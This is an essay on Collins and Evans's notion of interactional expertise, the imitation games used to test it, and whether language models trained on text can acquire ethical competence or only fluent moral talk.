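# Interactional Expertise and the Ethical Competence of Systems That Learn from Language Alone

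## The question and the terms it needs

Interactional expertise is the ability to speak the language of a practice and make sound judgements about it, learned through immersion in how its practitioners talk rather than by taking part. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans first used the term in print in 2002 to describe what a sociologist learns from spending years among scientists without doing any science. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another: advice columns, novels, court judgments, sermons and quarrels on internet forums. But no model has grown up in a family or lived among neighbours. Can training on this writing make a model competent in ethics, only good at talking about ethics, or something in between?

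People have long argued over a human version of this question. Most Catholic priests never marry, yet they prepare couples for marriage and listen to married people for decades. Cardinal Kevin Farrell, as head of the Vatican department for family life, told an Irish magazine that priests have "no credibility" in this work because they have never lived the experience. He said that when his nieces and nephews asked him about marital difficulties, he had no idea what to tell them. Karol Wojtyła, the future Pope John Paul II, had already answered this objection in *Love and Responsibility*, arguing that pastoral work gives a priest an experience of marriage that is indirect but "much more extensive". Roger Landry, a priest, recounts both views in the National Catholic Register's *Priests and Marriage Preparation*. He sides with Wojtyła and mentions grateful emails from couples he has prepared.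 These emails are not strong evidence, since disappointed couples seldom write.

Suppose, though, that one such adviser is good. He can tell a passing quarrel from a dangerous one, he knows that an argument about money is often about something else, and couples who follow his suggestions are mostly glad they did. He learned all this by listening. But he has never had to forgive a wife or ask her forgiveness, and he has no marriage of his own to compare with what couples tell him. These gaps may make his advice worse, or they may only make it surprising that the advice is good.

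A language model has been trained on far more accounts of marriage than a priest could hear in a lifetime. But the priest grew up in a family, and he has made promises, told lies and regretted them. Of the many practices that make up a moral life, he lacks only marriage, and he draws on the others in his work. A model has taken part in none of these practices, at least when it has just finished training on text.

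### Tacit knowledge

If asked how he recognises a dangerous quarrel, the adviser will probably give an unhelpful answer. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) argued that the term covers three different things.

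Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, for ordinary reasons such as keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to hear. Collins began his career by studying scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they could learn only through contact with one another was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by socialisation. Riding the same bicycle through traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, because the cyclist has to judge when a driver will give way and what counts as pushing in, and the answers vary from city to city.

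The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, but they differ in whether people could make them explicit. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, holds that this is possible in principle for the relational and somatic kinds, while the collective kind resists it "as far as we can foresee". In one of his examples, which is already close to ethics, a martial artist could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat. The move would succeed physically but would not be a right one, because what makes a move right is a collective matter.

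A model has no body, so it can have somatic tacit knowledge only as description, which may matter little for balance but a good deal for pain. It can acquire relational tacit knowledge once somebody writes that knowledge down. The serious dispute is over whether a community's writing conveys enough of its collective tacit knowledge, such as its unstated sense of what is cruel, tactful or owed, for a model to pick it up. Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in a less demanding sense. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that a system represents implicitly and that cause its behaviour. A system could have such knowledge without belonging to any community.

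### Three kinds of expertise and their common source

Contributory expertise is the ability to carry out a practice, and people acquire it by taking part. It is what people ordinarily mean by expertise, such as a surgeon's ability to operate or a physicist's ability to build a detector.

Interactional expertise is an understanding of a practice acquired through conversation alone. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish this understanding from the ability to carry out the practice, which they say nobody learns through conversation. They argue that a person can still come to understand the practice well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. Their boldest conjecture, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that such a person could pass for a practitioner in any test conducted only in language.

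Ubiquitous expertise is a skill that nearly every member of a society acquires by growing up in it. Speaking the native language is the stock example. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) also includes an understanding of the society's moral code and a sense of what is clean or dirty.

All of this rests on the claim that people become experts by joining a group and spending time with its members until the group's concepts and ways of doing things become second nature. In the process, they pick up tacit knowledge that no manual contains. Toddlers learn this way in their families, and doctoral students in their laboratories. A skill doesn't have to be rare to count as expertise. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that fluent English goes unnoticed in England but is a valuable skill in France, and that driving was an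 esoteric accomplishment when cars were new. People overlook how much is involved in ubiquitous skills because everybody has them. Collins blames this for science fiction's habit of treating fluent speech as the easy part of building a robot. When he wrote that, he could still call fluent speech by computers a distant dream.

On this account, socialisation makes someone fluent in a group's ways, whatever they are, and Collins accepts that a person can be an expert in astrology just as one can in astronomy. A child of slaveholders who perfectly mastered their moral code would then be an expert in his sense, but people mean more than that by being good at ethics. In *Expertise and Society* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson worries that Collins and Evans leave it unclear how immersion in talk produces expertise. Watson also argues that a concert pianist's playing gives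 little reason to expect that she talks well about music. Some people may likewise behave well but explain their conduct badly.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a vast body of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make a better one more likely next time. Collins compares the result to the predictive text on his own computer, which supplied "the world" after he typed "What is the highest mountain in t". The comparison is fair up to a point, but the scale changes what there is to learn. To predict well across whole libraries, a network has to pick up grammar, a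 great many facts, and the difference between a letter of condolence and a letter of complaint. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and, given half of a racist rant, will probably write the other half.

Post-training shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as the kinds of replies they want. They collect people's judgements of its outputs and reward the kind that people prefer. They also reward success on tasks with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models write out intermediate steps before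 they answer, rather than from size alone. Moral answers can't be checked the way mathematical ones can, so moral training depends heavily on examples and on people's opinions about which reply is better.

When a model gives a humane answer to a question about a dying parent, that may therefore be due to the millions of people who wrote the corpus, or to the much smaller number who decided how the model should sound. Collins thinks the second group socialises the model retrospectively, to make up for its lack of a childhood. Saying that these systems learn from language alone is also a simplification. Many also train on pictures and audio, and some now carry out errands on a computer with little supervision, which is a narrow way of taking part in human affairs. Still, nearly all of their acquaintance with moral life begins with text.

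### What ethical competence is

Ethical competence is the ability to recognise moral reasons, judge by them and act on them. This definition is close to the one the philosopher Seth Lazar gives in the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, where he divides the ability into analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act on them. An adviser who understands what he owes his brother but does not do it has analytical competence without practical competence.

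Correct verdicts do not establish even the analytical half. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their common mistakes, including the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and we would not say that it knew arithmetic. Similarly, a system could match a crowd's moral verdicts without grasping any of the reasons for them. Kilov and colleagues instead look for five abilities: noticing which features of a situation matter morally, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a judgement, and seeing when a necessary fact is missing.

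Moral performance means giving morally acceptable answers, whatever produces them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes the contrast between performance and competence from Julia Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Haas and colleagues start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a speaker knows (competence) and what the speaker does with it on a given occasion (performance). A model can also have the competence and still answer badly, just as tired people produce broken sentences in languages they know perfectly.

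### Three candidate answers

Every candidate answer to the report's question predicts that the model will reply well to familiar questions, so those replies can't show which answer is right. The predictions differ when the case is new, when someone has altered a familiar one, or when the model has to act.

If training gives a model *genuine competence*, the model should do well on cases whose answers nobody has written down. It should find what matters in an unfamiliar situation full of irrelevant detail. Its verdict should stay the same when a case is reworded without changing the moral facts, and should change when a small alteration is morally important. During a task such as managing someone's correspondence, it should act on the same reasons it cites in conversation, even if nobody raises an ethical question. Lazar leans toward the view that models have this competence, though he thinks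 only that current models are much closer to "at least some aspects" of moral competence than most people believe.

If a model has only *fluent talk*, its answers should be better on questions that people have discussed more. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make this case for science and for reasoning puzzles. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. A year or so later models were getting it right, and Collins and Thorne credit the change to what people had written in the meantime or to corrections that humans had put in by hand. They also describe "overshadowing", where the settled discussion of a question is so dominant that models still give the usual answer after a small change to the question has made that answer nonsensical. The equivalent in ethics would be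 a model that recites the standard treatment of a famous dilemma after the case has been changed so that no dilemma remains. Its stated reasons would have no effect on its conduct. The improvement on this one puzzle can't settle whether their explanation is right, because a model that had learned to reason better would also have improved over that year.

The answer *something between* has more than one version. In the version closest to Collins and Evans, a model is an interactional expert in moral life. It has analytical competence without practical competence, so it judges new cases well and gives reasons that experienced people respect, but this skill does not guarantee anything about how it will act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws a related distinction between identifying and evaluating moral considerations and a stronger sense of competence that also requires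 motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It holds that current models lack competence in the stronger sense. In another version, the limitation is in judgement itself, and a model weighs the morally important features sensibly once someone has pointed them out but is poor at noticing them unaided.

Collins and Evans suspect that a person's command of a practice language decays once they stop hearing it from practitioners. A model whose training has stopped should then slowly lose its feel for moral talk as people coin new words for wrongs and revise what counts as an insult. A competent model would also need to hear about these changes, but it should then be able to work out much of what to think of them. Conduct is of limited help in telling the answers apart. A model that talks well and acts badly fits both fluent talk and the interactional version of something between, so whoever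 finds such a gap still has to examine the model's reasoning.

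## Interactional expertise: understanding a practice through its language alone

In 1968 Collins struggled through *The Idea of a Social Science*, a short book by the philosopher Peter Winch. Collins says that it changed his life and that nearly all his later work came out of it. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, Winch held that people's concepts and actions are two aspects of one thing. In his example, a surgeon's scrubbing before an operation would be a meaningless ritual without the concept of a germ, and the concept would make no sense if surgeons still operated in dirty, bloodied waistcoats. Wittgenstein called this union of talk and action a form of life.

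Read strictly, the claim that concept and action are inseparable seems to rule out interactional expertise. It implies that people who never scrub for surgery should not understand germs, yet nearly everybody does. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) answers that concept and action are inseparable for a society but not for each of its members. Some people have to scrub, but everyone else can understand germs just by living among people who take them for granted when they talk.

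Collins reached this answer through a dispute about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher, objected by citing the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who had been blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Collins sided with Lenat about the body but held that computers would fail anyway because nobody could socialise them. The review contained the idea of interactional expertise but did not yet use the term.

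The name came from Collins's fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He began an intense decade with them in the mid-1990s, and within a few years he was joining in their technical talk. His 2002 paper with Evans defined interactional expertise loosely, as enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) gave the first full account, placing it between knowledge that people can state in propositions and bodily skill. *Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) sets out their strongest version of the claim.

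### The separation principle and the strong interactional hypothesis

According to the separation principle, language and practice together produce a community's form of life, and neither could do so alone, but an individual can come to understand that form of life completely through immersion in its language, without joining in the practices. By "understanding", Collins and Evans mean only what conversation or questioning can reveal. They define "language" broadly to include the practice of speaking, which is full of tacit knowledge that people learn by talking with fluent speakers. A person who learns tennis from talk is therefore not memorising statements about tennis.

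According to the strong interactional hypothesis, a person can in principle learn enough from talk to be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test made of language alone. The hypothesis is about the most that anyone could attain, so a sociologist who fails such a test after two years of fieldwork does not refute it.

Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, valuable because it provokes attempts to refute it, and they admit that they did not really believe it themselves. It is hard to test. Refuting it requires showing that the people who failed had every opportunity to learn, and confirming it requires showing that the people who passed had learned only from talk. Collins and Evans concede that both conditions are rare. A defender can nearly always attribute a failure to too little immersion, which makes the conjecture harder to refute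 than Popper would have liked.

The ordinary division of labour gives the separation principle better support. In gravitational-wave physics, one specialist designs the suspensions for mirrors and another does calculations. Each can do only one or two of the field's many jobs, and they coordinate by talking. An outsider who has learned the field's language lacks the mirror designer's speciality, but neither of them can do the other jobs. Managers of large projects and reviewers of grant applications also judge work they have never done. According to Collins, Dreyfus was driven to say that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, and the division of labour is a strong argument against that. It is a weaker argument that someone with no relevant practice at all could understand a field through its language, because the mirror designer's training in physics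 helps in understanding a colleague's calculations.

### An argument about noise

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript. These detectors are interferometers, which use laser light to compare the lengths of two arms, and anything else that disturbs the reading is noise. Relying on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that the team had not learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype to build machines costing $100 million with any confidence.

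Barish's reply seemed decisive. The prototype had already reduced noise to about the level the large detectors required, and arms a hundred times as long would supply the remaining factor of a hundred in sensitivity, so only engineering remained. He said an unknown source of noise might account for a factor of two, but not a factor of 20.

At this point in the transcript, Collins stops and invites his readers to work out what he should say next. They have followed the physics and probably feel they understand it. He tells them that if they can't find a reply, they have less interactional expertise than he does.

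Collins replied by asking whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which brightens the laser light by sending it back into the interferometer. Barish said that it had not. Collins then asked why the large detectors would need power recycling if extra length was enough, and Barish explained that they needed more light. Collins asked whether there could be noise that depended on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but that would be technical noise, which is boring and takes hard work to remove, and not fundamental noise. Collins answered that LIGO's previous director had seen unexpected noise appear whenever the configuration changed, and Barish classed that as technical too.

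Collins knew of a difference between the prototype and the planned detectors that Barish's argument had left out, and he recognised during the exchange that it mattered, without doing any calculation. A clear explanation of the physics doesn't give a reader that ability. The exchange is weaker evidence that he could match a physicist's judgement, because he had Spero's case to work from and Barish already had a distinction that preserved his conclusion. Nor did Collins think he had earned a say in the decision. In *Gravity's Shadow* (2004) he wrote that Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas Collins's own opinion had no consequences. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he has since called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

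### Reading without company

Collins and Evans use the term "primary source knowledge" for what people with a general education can learn by persevering with a field's professional journals, without spending time with the people who write them. It falls short of interactional expertise because journals contain more papers than a field takes seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed early sightings of gravitational waves, published a paper that linked those sightings to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like any other paper in the literature, but physicists ignored it, and a person had to have spent time among them to know that.

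Collins and Evans make the same point about parents who refused the MMR vaccine (for measles, mumps and rubella) because they believed it caused autism. Some had watched symptoms appear soon after a vaccination, and all had a great deal at stake. But they could not tell which persuasively written papers specialists regarded as cranky or out of date.

The philosopher Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 that a person could, in principle, acquire basic interactional expertise from primary sources alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, grant that reading can give a restricted understanding, enough to follow some of what experts say and to be understood by patient ones. They deny that it can supply collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which problems a field considers worth solving. Part of their reply is true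 by definition, because they treat immersion as part of interactional expertise. Weber's paper gives a more substantial reason, since physicists' disregard for it was at first unwritten, but Collins has since written about that disregard and now anyone can read about it. Language models look at first sight to be in the same position as the solitary reader, so it matters for them how much else eventually reaches print.

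### What the learner's body contributes

Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body, since its knees don't bend as human knees do and it would therefore have no use for the concept of a chair. In his 1996 review, Collins attributed it instead to the lion's company, since most of "its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies and lion-like interests". He argued that if people raised a cub capable of conversation, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its legs are different.

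Dreyfus and Collins both accept that a word like "chair" has the meaning it has because of what human bodies do. Dreyfus adds that a person fully grasps such a meaning only through bodily engagement with the world, which would mean that someone who has never engaged in a practice cannot fully understand it. Collins rejects this second premise. In his 2004 paper he accepts a social embodiment thesis, that a language depends on the kind of bodies its community has, but denies an individual one, that each learner needs such a body too. The first thesis doesn't imply the second, just as the history of English explains why its words mean what they do without explaining how any particular child learned them.

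Collins's boldest illustration is a thought experiment about a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth, and who learns about tennis entirely from long and intensive talk with players. He claims that this person could, in principle, understand tennis as well as someone who had played all their life. Madeleine is the nearest real case, but Collins and Evans admit that Sacks is an unreliable source for their purpose because he was writing for a different one.

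The philosopher Evan Selinger, who sided with Dreyfus, argued that Madeleine had more of a body than Lenat and Collins supposed. She had a sense of front and back, for example. In the four-part exchange by Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had established less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he called the body that Selinger's argument required "a vestigial thing", and asked how far the ability to become socialised declines as a body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus saw merit on both sides but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, suggested that the key might be how much of a body a creature needs before it can be embedded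 in a society. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, complained that Collins had wrongly portrayed Dreyfus as opposing every possible form of artificial intelligence.

Rodrigo Ribeiro and his co-author Lima pressed the point about Madeleine further. She was a daughter and a friend, they wrote; people fed and washed her, and she could thank them or complain about a bad day. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept this for the sake of argument and stop using her to show that a person needs only enough of a body to process speech. But they ask where she got her understanding of lives unlike her own, if not from conversation. That is a good reply for tennis or physics but a weaker one for ethics, because being cared for, giving thanks and complaining of bad treatment are already part of moral life,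 and Madeleine had done all of them.

By 2020 Collins had conceded more. He now distinguished the individual's own body from the species body, meaning the typical body of a species, and from a generalised body with senses, movement and a feeling for up and down. The species body matters because human brains evolved along with human bodies and human speech. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, in excellent conditions for socialisation, but never learn to talk. Collins therefore called his talking lion fanciful. He also called his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty", because Madeleine, unlike a computer, was born with a human brain. He left open whether engineers could build an equivalent brain without an evolved body. He also thought nobody had yet shown how much of a generalised body a learner needs. Human cases can't settle that, because every human has a generalised body.

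Collins also concedes that some limitations from birth might put aspects of tennis out of reach. He compares them to the case of feral children, who never speak fluently if they miss the chance to learn language in infancy, because the relevant part of the brain has not developed. He would therefore restrict his claims to people who have been unable to take part in a practice since early in life, rather than since birth. This excludes the tennis example as he first stated it, and also Madeleine, although Collins and Evans name her case as the hypothesis's first empirical foundation.

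The remaining dispute is partly about the word "understanding". In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins doubts that talk could enable anyone to imagine what it is like to give birth, suffer torture or feel sexual desire. He sidesteps the question of whether a person without those experiences really understands them by equating understanding with success in an imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and someone posing as one and tries to tell which is which. That definition is convenient for research, but it will not satisfy somebody who thinks that knowing what torture feels like is part of understanding why it is wrong.

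### How much immersion, and of what kind

Other critics accept that people learn from talk but disagree about who qualifies as an expert. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) objected that Collins treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equal knowers, which weakened a concept that would be more valuable if he defined it more rigorously. They also argued that he misunderstood embodiment and that his sociological outlook made the misunderstanding worse.

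Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, would widen the concept instead. They would return to the 2002 definition, the ability to "interact interestingly", and stop treating passing the imitation game as the mark of an expert. Their best example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and got researchers to change the rules for drug trials. The activists argued that for people with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, an unproven drug could be the lesser harm. Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists would probably have failed to pass as medical researchers, because they openly criticized the researchers and perhaps also because they spoke differently.

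Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement. They fear an "interactional expertise lite" that would admit anybody with a strong and engaging view of a science, including the parents who refused the MMR vaccine. They would ask how long a person has spent with the experts, and whether that person can tell credible papers from the rest without being told. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Plaisance and Kennedy mainly want to know who deserves a hearing, while Collins and Evans want to know who understands the science. The activists deserved a hearing on both counts. The researchers listened because the activists were fluent, but the activists' objection was a moral one about a risk they were running themselves.

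Another objection comes from Ribeiro and Lima, who distinguish learning from talk alone, learning from talk while also seeing the practice, and learning by doing it. They hold that how people learn a practice determines what kind of understanding they gain, and they say nobody has produced an example of expertise from talk alone. Collins himself had visited all the gravitational-wave detector sites. He and Evans answer that seeing a practice speeds up learning but is not necessary for it. A visitor to a detector sees concrete covers and steel tubes, but nothing that explains how detection works. Collins and Evans also cite their imitation games, in which blind people passed as sighted far better than the two researchers had expected.

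Collins and Evans tell a story about TAMA, a detector in Tokyo. Many physicists suspected that stray light bouncing off the inside of its beam tube was causing unexplained noise. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because knocking the tube didn't change the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Collins passed this on to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he ever knocked the tube himself, and he and Evans argue that it doesn't matter. They may be right about Collins. But Sanders managed a project with kilometres of beam tube, so how easily he accepted the point is poor evidence about a listener without that background.

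### Dependence on practitioners

Collins and Evans call interactional expertise on its own parasitical. For a community, this follows from the separation principle. People who only talked could never have developed the language of tennis, because there would have been no tennis for their talk to draw on. More speculatively, Collins and Evans suspect that an individual's command of the language also decays without practitioners' company. The likely reason is that practices change. When players adopt new strokes or physicists stop believing old papers, their talk changes too, and someone who no longer hears it goes on drawing the old distinctions. Collins and Evans say the idea still needs testing, and they find Goddiksen's grounds for disputing it unconvincing. Retired practitioners fall behind too, so decay alone would not distinguish people who only ever talked from those who once practised.

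This dependence also means that outsiders can't learn what practitioners don't say. Soldiers often claim that nobody who had experienced the front line would go to war again, and yet young people keep volunteering. Collins reasons that if talk can convey a practice, many more young people should already know the horror of war and refuse to go. He thinks they volunteer because soldiers seldom describe the worst to people who weren't there, and jingoistic talk takes its place. Dreyfus could answer that no amount of talk would have been enough, and the example is consistent with both explanations.

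Learning a group's language also depends on access, and criminal gangs and the very rich have little to gain from letting outsiders listen. Collins cites W. E. B. Du Bois's account of double consciousness, in which Black servants in America had to know their white employers' world as well as their own. The servants spent their working days immersed in their employers' world, while the employers had no need to learn about the servants' lives.

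## The imitation game: how interactional expertise is tested

The imitation game started as a party game. A man and a woman left the room and answered written questions, the man pretending to be a woman, and the other guests tried to tell which was which. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed putting a computer in the pretender's place to test machine intelligence. Collins and Evans recall that in the late 1980s Collins ran games with human players to try to prove that women were better than men at catching men who posed as women, but he failed. In 2004 the two began using the game to test for interactional expertise.

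### How a game runs

Suppose researchers want to know how well sighted people understand blindness. A blind judge types a question to two hidden players. One, the member, is also blind and answers as herself. The other, the pretender, is sighted and answers as if blind. The judge compares the answers, says which player she thinks is the pretender, rates her confidence from 1 to 4 and gives her reason. Then she asks another question. Judges usually ask six to eight questions, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021).

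Judges make up the questions themselves. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) report in *Groups and Individuals* that they told judges only to ask for reasons and explanations, to avoid questions about people in the room, and not to be offensive. A blind judge, for example, decides for herself what a sighted person is unlikely to know. The sociologist doesn't need to know this in advance, but the test is limited by how searching the judge's questions are.

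A single result is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges would go wrong anyway. Collins and Evans therefore play the game in both directions. In the "identify" condition, the pretender has had little contact with the members' group, as when sighted people pose as blind, and the judge should find the pretender easily. In the "chance" condition, the pretender has spent years immersed in the members' talk, as when blind people pose as sighted, and the judge should do no better than guessing at random. The conditions are named for these predicted results, which may not occur.

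### Scoring

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, give two formulas:

Identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)

Pass rate = 1 − identification ratio

A verdict counts as right or wrong if the judge's confidence was 3 or 4, and as "don't know" if it was 1 or 2.

Suppose judges read 200 exchanges and are confidently right about 90, confidently wrong about 50 and unsure about 60. The identification ratio is (90 − 50) ÷ 200, or 0.2, and the pass rate is 80%. Judges confidently took the pretender for the member in only 50 cases, a quarter of the total, so the pass rate does not mean that four pretenders in five fooled a judge. It is higher than a quarter because it measures how close the judges came to guessing. Judges who are guessing give a pass rate of 100%, and judges who are wrong more often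 than right give a higher one.

Researchers choose which confidence levels count as "don't know". Segersven and Henttonen (2026) used a language model as the pretender in *Cultural Competence in Context* and counted only a confidence of 1 as undecided. Their judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which gives an identification ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. There is some reason to discount hesitant verdicts. In *Who are you?* (2026), where interrogators had to recognise a particular person, those who were right reported an average confidence of 86%, compared with 72% for those who were wrong.

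### Collins among the physicists

In the game that tested Collins himself, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field, through a go-between who hid their addresses. The rules banned mathematical questions. Nine more physicists then read the exchange, knowing that one of the two respondents was Collins. According to Collins, seven said they could not tell who was who, and the other two took him for the physicist.

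No judge identified the real physicist, which is as good a result as a pretender could hope for. But all nine judges read the same seven pairs of answers, so their verdicts were not nine independent tests. If the physicist had written carelessly, that would have helped Collins with every judge. The seven undecided judges may also simply have been cautious.

Collins took a more informative test in 2015. By then he was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports that nine people answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and himself. Markers scored each answer separately from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32. Four gravitational-wave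 physicists gave the specialists an average of 27, Collins 25, the astronomers 19 and the social scientists 17. These markers could evidently tell good answers from poor ones, which the first game had not established, and they still put Collins close to the specialists. Two social scientists who knew nothing of the field gave every group between 17 and 20. One physicist from another university, who marked the answers later, gave Collins 19 and the specialists 25. Collins finds this puzzling and wonders whether his style gave him away.

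Collins also marked the answers himself, and he thought the physicists were all wrong on one question, which asked why anyone would build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air. Physicists had accepted that view ten years earlier but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered much more, and he had missed the change. This is a clear example of the decay that he and Evans suspected, although it comes from one man.

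Collins thinks the test understates his loss. He could repair a technical gap like this one in a short conversation, but he no longer knew whom to take seriously. Of 45 people who emailed about the first detected gravitational wave in the first two days, he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier, he would have known about 40. The test's eight physics questions could not reveal this because none required him to judge a physicist.

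### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins and Evans's first experiments of this kind, in 2004, involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people grow up among people who talk about colours all the time, so they should be able to pass as seeing colours normally. Most people without perfect pitch seldom hear anyone discuss what it is like to have it, so they should fail when they pretend to have it. Experiments with people blind from a very early age followed the same reasoning, since blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted, while most sighted people rarely talk with the blind.

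Collins reports that, as predicted, blind people passed as sighted far more often (86%) than sighted people passed as blind (13%). He says only that the numbers of participants in all these experiments were small. Even so, a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident, and general cleverness or a talent for acting would not explain it unless the blind players happened to be much cleverer or better actors. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) concluded from their early games that people well socialised in a group's language are "indistinguishable" from those who also have the practice. That conclusion is too strong for small experiments, which can show a large difference between two groups of pretenders but can easily miss a modest one between pretenders and members.

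### Religion and sexuality

Later games tested how well people understand those who live by a different faith or have a different sexuality. These subjects are closer to moral life than gravitational-wave physics is, since a practising Christian has views about how to live and what to feel guilty about.

The Cardiff researchers needed more pretenders for the religion games than a normal game provides, so they ran the games in stages. Practising Christian students first questioned a fellow Christian and a non-religious pretender in the usual way. The researchers then put the questions online, and a much larger group of non-religious students answered them as if they were Christians. Software paired each set of answers with a real Christian's answers to the same questions, and two other Christian students judged each pair. Evans and colleagues made 12 visits to seven European cities between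 2011 and 2013, and 2,306 online pretenders took part. The table gives their pass rates beside the share of people in each country who told the World Values Survey in 2005–6 that religion was important in their lives.

| City | First visit | Second visit | Religion important (country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo | 99% | – | 75% |
| Wrocław | 93% | – | 85% |
| Budapest | 84% | 59% | 38% |
| Cardiff | 74% | 61% | 40% |
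| Helsinki | 65% | 64% | 45% |
| Trondheim | 57% | 38% | 33% |
| Rotterdam | 24% | 17% | 30% |

Evans and colleagues had predicted the broad pattern. Where religion is part of everyday life, people who don't practise it still learn how believers talk. But the Rotterdam result surprised them. They now think many of their Christian players there came from the orthodox Protestant communities of the nearby Dutch "Bible Belt", which have their own schools, newspaper and political party, and so have little to do with outsiders. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

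In both Budapest and Trondheim, the two visits gave conflicting results. The researchers had the first set of Budapest transcripts judged again by Christians from Pécs, another Hungarian city, who were just as easy to fool, so the local judges were not the problem. They treated the 2012 Budapest result as an outlier, and for Trondheim they gave more weight to the visit that fitted the surveys. They say openly that they could not have settled these choices with a statistical test. But trusting the expected result over the unexpected one makes the theory harder to refute. The Palermo figure is also less reliable than it looks, because each of the 189 pretenders there answered one of only six sets of questions.

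A more serious difficulty for the idea of learning from talk alone is that some pretenders may once have practised Catholicism themselves. A non-religious student in Palermo may well have made a first communion and attended Mass for years with a grandmother. The high pass rates in Italy and Poland could therefore owe as much to childhood practice as to conversation, since the game measures what pretenders know, not where they learned it.

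Results for other groups are more scattered. *Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) reports, without giving figures, that in early trials at Cardiff straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christians. In South Africa, Collins and his colleagues found that white people understood black people much better than black people understood white people. Du Bois's account of double consciousness would suggest the opposite, and Collins says only that changing power relations may have something to do with it. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier Finnish games in which the children of Somali immigrants struggled to pass as majority Finns, although they had grown up in Finland. Living alongside a group evidently does not always teach people to talk like its members.

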